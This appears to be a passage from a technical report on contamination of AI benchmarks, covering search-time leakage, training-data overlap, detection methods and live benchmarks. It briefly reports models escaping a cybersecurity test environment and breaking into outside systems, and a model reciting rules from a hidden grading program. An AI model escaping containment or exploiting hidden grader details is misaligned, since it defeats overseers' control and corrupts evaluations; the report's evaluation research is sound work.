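Wang, Zhao and Chen argue that good retrieval should do this. A search tool is meant to find the most relevant document, which for a question written from a paper is often the paper itself. Two standard retrieval programs that used only the local collection found the source for more of the PubMedQA items, 55.0% and 53.4%.

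The argument holds for some tests but not others. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) offer a way to tell them apart. They count access to information as contamination if it lets a system reach the score by some means other than the ability the test is meant to measure.

Each PubMedQA question has a yes, no or maybe answer based on an abstract. A system that finds the abstract still has to interpret it, so the test still measures how well a system finds and reads evidence. Finding the source is a bigger problem for MedRBench if that benchmark is meant to measure diagnosis. A case report normally names the patient's disease, so a system that finds the report can copy the diagnosis without working it out, even though the report doesn't contain the benchmark's own question and answer.

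With o3-mini, the full system scored 82.4 on MedRBench, compared with 71.3 for the model alone, but it gained only 2.2 points on PubMedQA. Copied diagnoses could have caused the larger gain on MedRBench, but the difference doesn't prove that they did. Retrieval can also help a great deal in legitimate ways. With Qwen-3.5-9B, the system gained 7.2 points on NEJM-QA, where it never found a source.

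A test of figure reading is usually invalid if the model can retrieve the source paper. The yeast paper's Results section compares the two strains' densities in words, so a model that finds it can answer without looking at the plot. Sets that take their labels from authors' claims, such as MuSciClaims, M2-Verify and VeriSciQA, are the most exposed, because the paper's text contains the answer by design. SciFIBench is also exposed because its correct option is the published caption. A question about when the mutant's curve levels off is safer if the authors never mention the time, although a model might still find the underlying measurements in a supplementary file. If the test instead measures how well a system researches a question in the literature, finding the paper is part of the task.

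### Three levels of contamination during a search

Search-time contamination occurs when a model's search turns up material from the test or closely related to it. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide it into three levels by how much the material reveals. They studied six sets of medical text questions, mainly using Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent that searches the web in many steps and records each one.

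Benchmark metadata leakage is the mildest level. The search results include a web address suggesting that the page contains a copy of the test, such as a dataset page on Hugging Face (a site that hosts datasets and models) or a page of exam flashcards. The researchers detected this by comparing addresses with a list of patterns. The patterns include words as general as "question" and "test", so this method probably also flags some ordinary medical pages.

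Question-context leakage means that the agent opens a page with the question's wording or its source passage, but without the answer. To detect it, the researchers found the longest run of text that the page and the question share, and divided its length by the length of the question:

overlap = length of longest shared run / length of question

A score near 1 means the page contains almost the whole question. This method works for copied exam questions but can miss a source paper. If a pipeline has rephrased a sentence from the yeast paper as a question, the two may share only a few words in a row.

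Explicit answer leakage means that a page contains both the question and its correct answer. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, judged which pages met this definition, with instructions to reject questions that were merely similar. When people checked its judgements, about 95% of the cases it had flagged on MedQA were real. On part of another set, MedBullets, all the cases it flagged were real, and it found 83% of the real cases.

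This table compares the agent's score on each full set with its score on the questions whose search results contained no suspicious address. The last column shows the number of questions for which the agent found the explicit answer.

| Evaluation set | Full set | Without suspicious addresses | Explicit answer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 91.3% | 92.8% | 34 of 1,273 |
| MedMCQA | 87.3% | 90.2% | 507 of 2,089 |
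| MMLU, medical part | 94.9% | 94.2% | 42 of 544 |
| MedXpertQA | 40.6% | 37.6% | 23 of 2,450 |
| HLE-149 | 24.8% | 20.8% | 3 of 149 |
| MedBullets | 76.2% | 74.4% | 9 of 298 |

Wang, Zhang and colleagues report that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4%. This appears to be the gap of four percentage points on HLE-149, a set of biology and chemistry questions, and it is weak evidence. The agent correctly answered 16 of the 77 questions without suspicious addresses and 21 of the other 72, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It found explicit answers to three questions and got all three right, but counting them as wrong would lower the score by only two points.

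### Why the comparison can mislead

Comparing the two groups of questions works only if they are equally difficult. Wang, Zhang and colleagues state this as an assumption, but it looks doubtful. On MedMCQA the agent did better on questions without suspicious addresses, which would suggest that contamination lowered its score if the groups were equally difficult. More likely, the agent searches longer on hard questions, which gives it more chances to find a suspicious page.

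Whether contamination appears to inflate the agent's score depends on which questions count as contaminated. If we leave out only the 507 MedMCQA questions for which the agent found the explicit answer, its score on the rest is about 85%, roughly 2.5 points below its score on the full set, which suggests inflation. Using another definition of contamination on the same data suggests the opposite.

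The share of leaked questions is also a poor guide to how much leakage inflates scores. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both question and answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 99% with web search and 97% without, because it could already answer nearly all of them unaided.

A better method is to ask the same questions again without access to the leaked material. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the term, tested three search agents made by Perplexity. The agents retrieved copies of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions, from Hugging Face for about 3% of its questions. When the researchers blocked the site and repeated the leaked questions, accuracy fell by about 15%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, comparing leaked questions with the others had shown no benefit from the leak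 for the agent Sonar Deep Research, but the repeated run did show one.

Luo and Peng (2026) point out in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* that blocking a site can also change what else the agent finds and reads. They control for this by giving a model the same question under three conditions: it has only the permitted material, it can also find a document with the correct answer, or it can also find the same document with a wrong answer of the same kind. On 135 questions about Wikipedia articles, three open models scored 19.1 to 25.9 points higher with the correct document than with the wrong one. Part of this gap arises because the wrong answer lowers scores, so the gap measures how closely the models follow the document, not how much a leak would raise their scores.

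Leaked answers can also hide differences between models. The larger of two Qwen models scored 5.0 points higher than the smaller without an added document, but 0.6 points lower when both could find the correct answer.

The same design would work for figures. A model could answer the yeast question from the plot alone, then with the paper's sentence added, and then with that sentence changed from "less than half" to "more than half". If its answer changes with the sentence, the model is relying on the text over the plot.

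### Searching with the figure itself

All these studies concern text questions. No one seems to have published a measurement of how often a search tool can find a paper from one of its figures.

The nearest evidence comes from *When Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026), a test of detecting video misinformation. The researchers submitted 16 frames from each video to Google Lens, which searches the web for matching images, and collected up to ten results per frame. They found the original video for 26% of the items. Repeated text searches based on the people, places and events in the videos found the original for up to 60%, with no more than six candidates examined per item. Image search worked when a frame matched a thumbnail or cover image, but search engines do not reliably index frames from the middle of a video.

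Published figures are probably easier to find, because journals and PubMed Central display them as separate images on web pages. A cropped panel may be harder to match than the whole figure, but an agent that can read the figure doesn't need an image match. It can search for a name in the legend, such as "YLM-417", as easily as for a name in the caption.

### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is a text filter, which takes almost no computation. Li, Li and colleagues discard any generated question that matches one of 21 patterns, including "the paper", "the authors" and "provided text". But this filter targets questions that depend on an unseen document, not questions that can be traced to their source. It would delete "According to the authors, which strain grew faster?", which doesn't identify a paper, and keep "How much slower does YLM-417 grow?", which may identify a single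 one. It would also delete a harmless question that mentions "the study group".

A separate instruction in the prompt used by Li, Li and colleagues addresses some of the real clues to the source paper by telling the model to replace sample codes, instrument names and regional names with generic descriptions. The later checks test whether a question makes sense on its own and agrees with the paper, but not whether someone could trace it. Making a question understandable without the paper can also make it easier to trace, because the question has to include more of the paper's details. Traceability matters less here than it would for a figure test, because Li, Li and colleagues are producing training data from text.

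Builders can also remove identifying metadata from the public files, but this makes it harder for outsiders to check an item against its paper, and many open licences require credit to the authors. A builder could publish one list of all the source papers and keep the links between papers and items in a restricted file. Auditors with access to that file could check the items, but a search agent could still use the public list to narrow its search.

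Deleting every traceable item changes what the set measures. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) describes a similar case in software, where a model reads a problem report and finds the file that needs fixing. Of the benchmark's 199 reports, 63 already named such a file. After the researchers removed the reports that leaked the answer and the ones paired with them for comparison, the remaining reports had 172 words, compared with 328 for those removed. In a figure set, deletion would probably remove the most detailed captions and leave the vague ones, which are more likely to fit several figures.

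Blocking websites leaves the test questions unchanged, but the same paper may be on a journal's site, in a preprint archive and on an author's own page. Blocking all of PubMed Central would hide the source of a medical question, but also much of the legitimate evidence. When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, overall scores fell only slightly, and they suspect that other sites also host leaked material. Restricting access to the test files has a similar weakness. The official copies of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA were already behind access controls, but other users had uploaded open copies. Some had also removed the canary string, a marker that helps developers keep a test out of training data.

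Search engines can also exclude pages published after a certain date. For a figure test, the cut-off would have to come before the first preprint of each source paper. Han and colleagues used a filter that relied on dates in each page's metadata, which some pages lack.

The strongest option is a closed test environment, where every model searches the same fixed collection of documents. Wang, Zhang and colleagues recommend this, together with public records of each agent's searches. If the test is about reading figures, the collection must exclude the source papers. A specialised collection does not prevent leakage by itself. Valyu, an agent with a curated search system, opened no leaked answers in 100 MedQA questions but had a high leakage rate on PubMedQA, because its system includes PubMed. The study gives that rate as 78% in one place and as 65 of 100 questions in another. A closed environment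 takes work to build, and scores from it may not predict how an agent performs on the open web.

Closed environments can also fail. Angulo and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which models escaped a cybersecurity test environment and broke into outside systems, though that test ran with deliberately relaxed safety settings. They also argue that a builder cannot certify a set as free of search-time contamination, because this depends on what the model could reach in each run. Whoever reports a score therefore has to state which tools the model had and check the search records. For a test of figure reading, it is simpler to switch off search, but a model may still remember the paper.

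## Has the model been trained on the material?

A model without search tools may still have been trained on a paper used to build the test. This contamination has three degrees, depending on whether the training data contains the paper's text, the figure with its caption, or the finished test item with its label.

| In the training data | What the model may do with the yeast figure |
|---|---|
| The paper's text | Recall that the mutant reached less than half the wild type's density |
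| The figure with its caption | Recognise the plot and recall its caption |
| The item with its label | Recall that the correct option is "about 20 hours" |

As with search, how much training on the material compromises an evaluation set depends on where the labels come from. A model can learn the answers from the paper's text if the items are made from authors' claims, or from the figures and their captions in the case of SciFIBench. In any set, a model trained on the finished items can learn their labels, including wrong ones.

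The first degree is close to unavoidable for open-access papers, because their licences let anyone copy them. To leave a paper out, a developer would have to know that a test uses it and find every copy. Including it takes almost no extra computing. Baidu trained one open language model on 33.5 trillion tokens (word fragments), according to the model's release page, *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026). If a paper has about 15,000 tokens, 572,000 arXiv papers come to 8.6 billion, less than 0.03% of that total.

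A model may retain nothing useful from a paper it was trained on. The paper's presence in the training data could therefore distort the score, but evaluators have to measure whether it does.

### Collections used for both training and testing

ArXivQA, VeriSciQA and half of SciFIBench all draw on ArXivCap, a collection of 6.4 million arXiv images. That half of SciFIBench has 1,000 questions, each with one correct figure. ArXivQA uses a random 0.55% of the ArXivCap images, so training on ArXivQA probably exposes a model to five or six of those figures. Training on all of ArXivCap may expose it to all of them, each with the caption marked correct in SciFIBench.

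VeriSciQA can cause the third degree of contamination by itself, because it scored models on 2,000 of the items it released for training. Any later model trained on the full set will have seen those items with their labels.

In medicine, the shared source is PubMed Central. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks* (Xu, Wu and Ryu, 2026) describes PMC-OA, a collection of PubMed Central figures, as part of essentially every open training mix that covers biomedicine. The medical claims in M2-Verify are about figures from MedICaT, which also come from PubMed Central, so many medical models have probably trained on some of M2-Verify's test figures.

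The most extreme overlap reported here is among question sets built from tissue slides rather than published figures. Several teams have built such sets from slides in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive of tumour data. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?*, cite an earlier finding that the training part of one set, WSI-Bench, includes 92.3% of the cases in a second set and every test case in a third.

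### Splitting by paper

Builders who release training and test items together can at least avoid splitting related items between the two. Ansari and colleagues divide M2-Verify into training (60%), validation (20%) and test (20%) sets, and keep all the claims from one paper in the same set. Otherwise the training set might contain the claim that the mutant reached less than half the wild type's density, and the test set the edited claim that it reached more than half. If they had assigned claims at random, and a test claim had one related claim, there would have been a 60% chance that the related claim was in the training set. With four related claims, the chance that at least one was in the training set would have been 1 − 0.4⁴, or 97%.

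This split protects the scores of models trained on M2-Verify's own training set, but it doesn't prevent contamination from outside training data. The figures and captions in M2-Verify were already public, so a model could have learned all the ones in the test set before M2-Verify existed.

Even splitting training and test data by paper is sometimes not enough, because two papers may show the same patient or plot the same public dataset, and a pipeline may count a preprint and its journal version as different papers. For CleanSlide, a set of 148,654 questions about 9,985 slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, Zhang and colleagues keep separate both the patients and the hospitals or other sites that supplied the tissue. A simple classifier can identify a slide's site from its features, so a model could learn what is typical of each site instead of how to interpret the tissue.

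Even this strict split guards against contamination only for models trained on CleanSlide. Other pathology models may have been trained on the same slides through WSI-Bench, and CleanSlide reuses some of WSI-Bench's questions. Testing on slides from other sources is fairer, and Zhang and colleagues also tested the models on two collections of such slides.

### Searching the training data for the images

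If the training data are public, researchers can search them for the test images. A program compares the images' embeddings and counts two images as a match if their embeddings are similar enough.

*Dynamic Multimodal Evaluation with Flexible Complexity by Vision-Language Bootstrapping* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared the images in three tests, built mostly on everyday photographs, with those in three training collections, the largest of which had 100 million images. Two images counted as a match if their similarity was above 0.9. In the worst comparison, 84.46% of the test images had a match. GPT-4 then judged whether the matching training image's caption was enough to answer the test question. In the worst case, it was enough for 33.13% of the questions. Both percentages are maximums from 2024 and do not carry over to scientific figures.

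A fixed threshold is especially doubtful for figures, because two growth curves with the same axes and colours can have nearly identical embeddings even if they come from different experiments. *LMMs-Eval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that it was difficult to choose one threshold for all datasets. Its method instead converts each image into a sequence of 32 codes and looks for runs of eight codes, about a quarter of the image, that also occur in the training data. The method found that ChartQA, a test of reading charts, contained images identical to some in the training data of LLaVA, an open vision-language model. The overlap was more than 20%, and LLaVA's training data did include ChartQA's training set.

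Xu and colleagues went further and looked at the matches. They compared three sets of medical image questions with 1.85 million figures from PubMed Central, using two programs to compute the embeddings. For each program, they chose a threshold so strict that only 1% of the PubMed Central figures matched another figure in that collection.

| Images | Flagged by the first program | Flagged by the second, stricter program |
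|---|---|---|
| SLAKE, radiology | 19.8% | 4.2% |
| VQA-RAD, radiology | 4.9% | 0.9% |
| 2,000 paintings | 0% | 0% |

With either program, SLAKE's rate is four to five times VQA-RAD's. But switching programs changes SLAKE's rate by about the same factor, so a single percentage of "contaminated images" means little.

Together, the two programs flagged 20 SLAKE images. Xu and colleagues placed each one beside its match and found at most one true duplicate. The other 19 pairs showed the same part of the body from the same angle in different patients. The models also had no clear advantage on the flagged images. Two of the four assigned slightly higher probability to the correct answers for flagged images than for the rest, and the other two assigned slightly lower.

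The method can also miss real duplicates. A panel cropped from a compound figure, for example, may not resemble the whole figure closely enough to cross the threshold. Xu and colleagues inspected only flagged pairs, so they would not have seen such misses. Researchers can search only the training collections they can obtain, and the companies behind the leading models rarely publish theirs.

### Changing the items

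When the training data are secret, researchers can still study how the model behaves. For example, they can change an item in a way that should not matter to someone who understands it, and see whether the score falls.

Song, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Both Text and Images Leaked!*, use two such changes. For multiple-choice questions, they shuffle the options so that the correct one changes position. For captions, they translate the original into Chinese and back, hide a keyword in both versions, and ask the model to fill it in while showing it the image. A model that does better on the original wording may have memorised it.

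The researchers checked the method by deliberately including 1,340 test questions from ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, in the training data for a small version of LLaVA. Across three versions, the leak raised average accuracy by 9.0 points on the original questions and 5.9 points on the shuffled ones, because a model that remembers the words of an answer can find it in any position. The test relies on the difference between these gains, which was only about 3 points, so it detected the leak but showed a third of the inflation. It worked better on captions, where the leak added 5.2 points with the original wording and 1.1 with the new wording. The caption version is therefore the better one to follow for a set like SciFIBench.

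Shuffling the answer options also changes the answers of models with no known leak. Song and colleagues tested the publicly released LLaVA-1.5-7B on ScienceQA's test questions, and 10.5% of its answers went from right to wrong after shuffling. Others went from wrong to right, and overall accuracy rose by 1.3 points. So a changed answer on a single item is not evidence that the model has seen that item. Shuffling also cannot detect the first two degrees of contamination, because papers and captions contain no answer options.

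For images, the equivalent is to redraw the figure. In *CHIMERA*, Chi, Hou and colleagues (2025) had a model reduce each of 7,500 Wikipedia diagrams to short statements of how its elements are related, then drew those statements as a plain network of labelled nodes. They expected the networks to be easier to read than the originals, but on the 1,500 test diagrams, 15 open models averaged 85.0% with the originals and 83.2% with the networks. They interpret the gap as slight use of memorised images.

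That interpretation is plausible but weak. Models have been trained on far more ordinary diagrams than networks of this kind, so the originals may be easier for them to read. Missing information is a less likely explanation, since the average was 91.0% when the same statements were written as sentences.

### Unusually probable answers

With open models, researchers can also measure the probability a model assigns to each published answer. A high probability may mean that the model was trained on the item, or that the answer is easy to guess.

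Xu and colleagues made this mistake in an early draft and later corrected it. For each of four models, they listed the 25 SLAKE answers that were most unusually easy for that model. Two of the models had the same 25, which is 42 times the overlap expected by chance, and the draft attributed this to shared training data. They then added BLIP-2, a general model from 2023 with no known training on medical questions, and its list contained the same 25 answers. Most of the answers were short, such as "yes", "no" or the name of an organ, and they withdrew their explanation.

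Another of their tests uses the order of the items. If a model trained on a published file, its answer probabilities may follow a pattern in the published order that disappears when the items are shuffled. They compared the published order with 10,000 random ones. On a public copy of OmniMedVQA, another set of medical image questions, the published order stood out for all five medical and general models but not for BLIP-2. On PathVQA, it stood out for one of the four models they tested and also for BLIP-2, probably because the file groups questions from the same source.

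The OmniMedVQA result may be weaker evidence of a leak than it appears. Xu and colleagues can rerun the test from one saved score per item, which suggests that the models never read the items in sequence. If so, the test detects clusters of easy answers in the file rather than memory of which item comes next.

### Letting a model continue the test

The most direct method is to check whether a model writes out test items without being given them. Qin, Xie and colleagues tried this on four open base models and 20 text benchmarks in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026). A base model has completed the main stage of training, in which it learns to continue text, but not the later stages that turn it into an assistant.

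The researchers gave each model some solved examples and one test question, then made it keep generating text after the answer. A base model tends to continue with more questions in the same format. The researchers compared these questions with the test items that were not in the prompt. They counted an item as leaked only if the model reproduced the full question, all the options and the correct answer together. They ignored differences in capitalization and spacing but did not accept paraphrases.

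Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 155 of the 448 questions in GPQA-Main, or 34.6%. It may have learned them from one of the unofficial open copies of GPQA. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base and Hy3-preview-Base reproduced none, and MiMo-V2.5-Base also reproduced none under this rule. Baidu advertises its model as "a clean research baseline", meaning a single checkpoint from which to compare training methods, rather than a model that hasn't seen the test questions.

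Qin and colleagues then recalculated each model's scores, counting every leaked item as wrong. ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks fell by 16.6 points, from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models. The other three models' averages fell by between 1.3 and 5.0 points.

The 16.6 points are not an estimate of how much the leak inflated the average, because ERNIE could have answered some of the leaked items anyway. The published scores are detailed enough to work out how it did on the items it reproduced and on the rest:

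| Benchmark | Items reproduced | Original score | Score with leaked items wrong | Accuracy on reproduced items | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Main, graduate science | 34.6% | 59.2% | 32.8% | 76% | 50% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | 92% | about 86% |
| OpenBookQA, school science | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | 99% | 97% |

If the leaked GPQA questions were about as hard as the others, ERNIE would have scored about 50% without the leak, close to the other three models' scores of 47.5% to 50.9%. The inflation would then be 9 points instead of 26. OpenBookQA shows almost no visible inflation, although 85% of its items leaked. These estimates are too low if ERNIE was also trained on items that it did not reproduce.

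Exact reproduction is strong evidence that a model was trained on the material, because it is very unlikely to match a long question, four options and the right answer word for word by chance. ERNIE also reproduced some items in the order of the test file, and one reproduced programming problem included the original's misspelling of "example".

A model can sometimes reproduce test items without having been trained on them. WinoGrande consists of pairs of sentences that differ by one word, so a model given one can easily write the other. All four models reproduced 12.6% to 14.4% of it, including those with few matches elsewhere, and Qin and colleagues do not count this as leakage. The same caution would apply to MuSciClaims and M2-Verify, where many false claims are true claims with a word or two changed.

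However, Qin and colleagues warn that a result of zero does not show that the training data were clean. A model may have memorized an item but need a different prompt to produce it, or may reproduce it with one word changed. The result also depends heavily on what counts as a reproduction. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the questions in HumanEval+, a programming test, but only 6.1% together with that test's own reference solution. HumanEval+ takes its questions from an older test, HumanEval, and ERNIE reproduced 96.3% of that one complete with solutions. Continuation also cannot detect the first degree of contamination, because training on the yeast paper does not teach a model the wording of a question that somebody later wrote from it.

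Finished assistants are harder to test in this way, because they normally stop after answering. Qin and colleagues instead looked for details that an assistant could have learned only from the test. They asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions for 66 computer tasks, and on 34 of them it listed rules that were in the hidden grading program but not in the task. Its predecessor did so on 6. When the task was to harmonise a melody in the style of Bach, Kimi K3.1 Pro listed the range of each of the four voices, but this is weaker evidence than the totals because those ranges are standard musical knowledge.

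All these benchmarks consist of text, but parts of the method would also work for figures. Researchers could run the continuation test on the questions, options and labels of a figure set to look for leaked items. To look for the second degree, they could show a model the yeast figure without its caption and check whether it writes the caption word for word, including details that the plot doesn't show. Known label errors could serve the same purpose as the misspelled word. A model that reads the plot correctly should not give the wrong label as its answer, so frequent matches would suggest that it was trained on those labels, unless it misreads the figures in the same way as the model that wrote the questions.

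## Do questions from new papers solve the problem?

Contamination is hard to detect after training, so some builders try to prevent it with live benchmarks such as LiveXiv, which they regularly rebuild from newly published material. If a model's training data ends in August, the model can't have trained on a paper that first appears in October, or on questions written from it later.

Using questions from new papers is sound in principle, but it requires knowing when the material first became public and when the model's training data ends. Either date can be wrong or unknown. New papers also give no protection if the model can search the web.

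### Two uncertain dates

The following history of the yeast paper is invented, but the model dates are real. They come from *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) and, for GPT-5.5, from *LibEvoBench* (2026), a test of whether models know the current versions of software libraries.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro's training data ends |
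| June 2025 | The researchers post the paper as a preprint |
| 31 August 2025 | GPT-5.2's training data ends |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.5's training data ends |
| January 2026 | A journal publishes the paper |
| February 2026 | A pipeline turns the plot into items and releases them |

GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 may both have trained on the preprint, including the plot and its caption, but Gemini 3 Pro cannot have. A pipeline that goes by the journal's date would wrongly treat the paper as new to all three models. Any model with a cut-off after February 2026 may also have trained on the questions and their labels.

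Gaps of this length are normal. The LiveXiv paper appeared on arXiv in October 2024 and at a conference the following spring. *ScienceMeter* (2025), a study of how models take up new scientific knowledge, leaves a three-month buffer around each cut-off because papers are often online before their official publication date. That buffer would have been too short for the yeast preprint, which came out seven months before the journal version. A pipeline that uses only arXiv can date each paper by its first version, which removes most of this problem. But that date doesn't show whether a figure had already appeared in a thesis, a talk or an earlier paper.

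Models' training cut-off dates are often missing. Alibaba publishes none for its Qwen3.5 models, and *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* found none for three of the ten models it tested. For a fourth, Qwen 2.5 32B, it lists the month of the model's release, which looks more like an upper limit than the actual cut-off.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) plan to renew *LiveClin*, their medical question set, twice a year, but it still ran into the ageing problem. They used case reports from the first half of 2025 and posted the set in February 2026. By then GPT-5.2 was already out, with a knowledge cut-off later than all of those reports.

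Some live benchmarks also keep old questions on purpose. LiveBench, a set of text questions, replaces about a sixth of its questions each month, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind claims of record scores. A question can therefore stay in use for about six months. A score on any live benchmark means little without the version of the question set and the model's training cut-off.

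### Do models score higher on old papers?

If training on papers inflates scores, models should do better on papers from before their cut-off. Shabtay and colleagues made a version of LiveXiv that allows an extreme comparison. Version 0 has about 4,500 questions from 100 papers published in 2010, while version 1 uses recent ones. These are the scores of 2024 models on the figure questions:

| Model | Papers from 2010 | Recent papers |
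|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 75% | 75.4% |
| Qwen2-VL | 67% | 66.6% |
| InternVL2-8B | 62% | 62.3% |
| GPT-4o | 51% | 60.3% |
| Average of all 17 models | about 47% | 47.1% |

The models had no advantage on papers that had been public for over a decade. GPT-4o scored nine points lower on them, the opposite of what contamination would cause. It also scored 51% on version 3, which uses recent papers, so something other than the papers' age seems to affect its score.

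This is some evidence that having trained on a paper doesn't help much with LiveXiv's questions. But older figures may be harder to read, which could hide a benefit. LiveXiv's no-image test may also have removed evidence of a benefit, since it probably discards many questions that a model could answer from memory. Version 0 can't show the effect of training on the questions themselves either, because they were new even though the papers were old.

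In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in text questions and looked for the reason. They had o4-mini write 1,643 questions from mathematics and physics arXiv papers spanning 26 months, and gave them to eight models with different cut-offs. Accuracy averaged 2.2 points higher on questions from papers dated after the model's cut-off (95% interval 0.6 to 3.8).

Zhang and colleagues then blanked out key terms in the abstracts of 400 of the papers and asked three of the models to fill them in. This time accuracy was 0.7 to 2.3 points lower on papers from after the cut-off. On abstracts from an earlier collection of mathematics papers, the accuracy of three older models fell by 3.5 to 5.3 points. They conclude that the tested models no longer recognise the material once a model has rewritten it into a new question.

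A steady score before and after the training cut-off therefore doesn't prove that a model hasn't trained on the papers, because the questions may be too far from the original wording for memory to help. The questions in this study also needed at least five steps of reasoning, so remembering an abstract would not be enough to answer them. Using new papers probably matters more for SciFIBench and MuSciClaims, which keep the papers' own wording.

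LiveClin is a counterexample. A model wrote its questions too, yet GPT-5 scored as high as 45.0% on cases from before its cut-off and nearly 10 points lower on later ones. A diagnosis is a short fact, so it may survive rewriting better than a mathematical argument. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop partly to contamination and partly to outdated medical knowledge. Comparing scores by date can't separate the two, since a model that wasn't trained on text about a new treatment will also do worse on recent cases.

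Even a real effect may not show up as a sudden drop at the cut-off. In *LibEvoBench*, models did worse on recently changed features of software libraries even when their training data ended after every version in the test was released. *LibEvoBench* attributes this to how little code using the newest versions existed at the time. Similarly, the training data may contain a month-old paper only once, but contain a ten-year-old paper along with hundreds of others that cite it and repeat its findings.

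Comparisons across a cut-off also need similar questions on both sides. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026), a live test of repairing software crashes, checks this by comparing the sizes of the correct repairs. The correct repair is one to five lines long for 42% of the older bugs and 47% of the newer ones. *LiveK12Bench* (2026), a set of school exam questions, matches its 2025 and 2026 batches by subject and by whether the questions include images. Both checks help, but two short repairs or two physics questions can still differ a lot in difficulty.

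### What the changes in rank mean

Shabtay and colleagues also compared the models' ranks on LiveXiv with their average ranks on three older tests: DocVQA (scanned documents), ChartQA (charts) and AI2D (school science diagrams). InternLM-XComposer2.5, an open model, fell from an average rank of 5.0 to 9.5, and the related InternLM-XComposer2-4KHD fell from 6.3 to 10.5. Phi-3 Vision rose from 9.0 to 6.0. Shabtay and colleagues see the drops as a sign that the older tests may be contaminated.

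Differences between the tasks could also produce these drops. About 44% of LiveXiv's table questions require arithmetic. On table questions that only require reading, XComposer2.5 scored 74.6%, slightly ahead of GPT-4o's 73.0%. On arithmetic questions it scored 29.7%, against GPT-4o's 40.6%. A model like this will rank well on a test that mostly requires finding text in a document and lower on one with many calculations, even if it has never seen either test.

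The older ranks also come from scores in the models' original publications, which may have used different prompts and settings, and a few of those scores are missing. A better test would be to write new questions to the same specification as ChartQA and give them to the same models in the same way. If XComposer2.5 still fell by four places, contamination would be a much more likely explanation.

### Comparing scores from different batches

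A live benchmark replaces its questions, so a lower score on a new batch may mean that the model no longer benefits from contamination or that the new questions are harder. In LiveXiv's version 3, three models took turns writing questions. The average score on table questions was 52.5% for the part that Qwen2-VL-72B wrote, and 44.5% and 41.7% for the other two parts. Shabtay and colleagues suggest that Qwen wrote easier questions.

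The set of tested models also changes between versions. The average score on figure questions rose from 47.1% in version 1 to 50.7% in version 2, but Shabtay and colleagues had added two models, one of them among the best. The average for the original 17 models rose only to about 48.5%.

The obvious solution is to test every model on every batch, but this is expensive, and companies withdraw old models. Shabtay and colleagues instead estimate most of the scores with the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing. It gives each AI model a skill and each question a difficulty on the same scale, and the probability of a correct answer is

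P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(skill − difficulty)))

P is 50% when skill equals difficulty, 73% when skill is one unit higher, and 27% when it is one unit lower.

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that all the questions in a batch are equally difficult. On an old batch with difficulty 0, model A has skill 1.4 and scores 80%, while model B has skill 0.4 and scores 60%. The builder then tests only model A on a new batch, and it scores 69%. Solving the formula for A gives

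skill − difficulty = ln(0.69 / 0.31) = 0.8

so the new batch has a difficulty of 1.4 − 0.8 = 0.6. Model B's estimated score on it is

1 / (1 + exp(−(0.4 − 0.6))) = 45%

Both scores are lower than before, but neither model has got worse.

One model's answer is weak evidence of how hard a question is, so Shabtay and colleagues retest three to five models. They take questions from the previous batch that range from easy to hard and, for each one, pick the model whose chance of answering correctly, P, is closest to 50%. That model has the largest P × (1 − P), so its answer is the most informative. Because the questions vary in difficulty, the selected models cover a range of skill. The difficulty estimate for a single question is rough, but much of the error cancels out over thousands of questions.

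Shabtay and colleagues had also tested the other models, so they could compare the estimates with real scores. They found that retesting three to five of the 19 models was generally enough to estimate the overall scores and ranking, even when going from the 2010 papers to the recent ones. Estimates were less accurate for single fields, and for version 3 when it included the questions Qwen wrote.

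The formula gives each model a single skill level, so it can't represent a model like XComposer2.5, which is better than GPT-4o at reading tables but worse at arithmetic. If the new batch of questions has more arithmetic than the old one, the estimates will be inaccurate.

The formula also can't tell whether scores fell because the new questions are harder or because models had memorised some of the old ones. In the example, suppose that model A had memorised part of the old batch and that the new batch is no harder. The formula still assigns the new batch a difficulty of 0.6 and lowers the estimate for model B from 60% to 45%, although B never memorised anything. Retesting several models helps only if most of them are uncontaminated.

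### A renewal in two hours

*MMBench-Live* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, presented in July 2026) describes the cheapest renewal process in this report. Its pipeline made 5,900 new items for MMBench, a general test of image understanding, for about $30 and in one to two hours per update. It takes images from specified websites, Google image searches limited to the past year and recent uploads to the photo-sharing site Flickr, and doesn't use papers.

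To keep the new version similar to the old one, a model identifies recurring features in the old items for each task, such as maps in questions about spatial relations. The pipeline then searches for images with the same features. If fewer than seven of the first ten results fit the task, a model rewrites the search, up to three times.

To check answers, the pipeline requires the model that writes a question to also write a plan for solving it. Separate programs carry out the plan by locating objects, reading text or estimating distances, and report the results in words. A text-only model then answers the question from those reports. The pipeline keeps the item only if this answer matches the label. The text-only model never sees the image, so it can't directly repeat a misreading of it, but it still relies on the programs to read the image correctly.

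People checked random samples of 10% of the images for each task three times and found 96.06% of the answers correct. At that rate, around 230 answers in the full set would be wrong. In one wrong answer, the programs correctly located an orange and a yellow toy car in a tilted grid, but the text-only model mistook a row of the grid for a diagonal.

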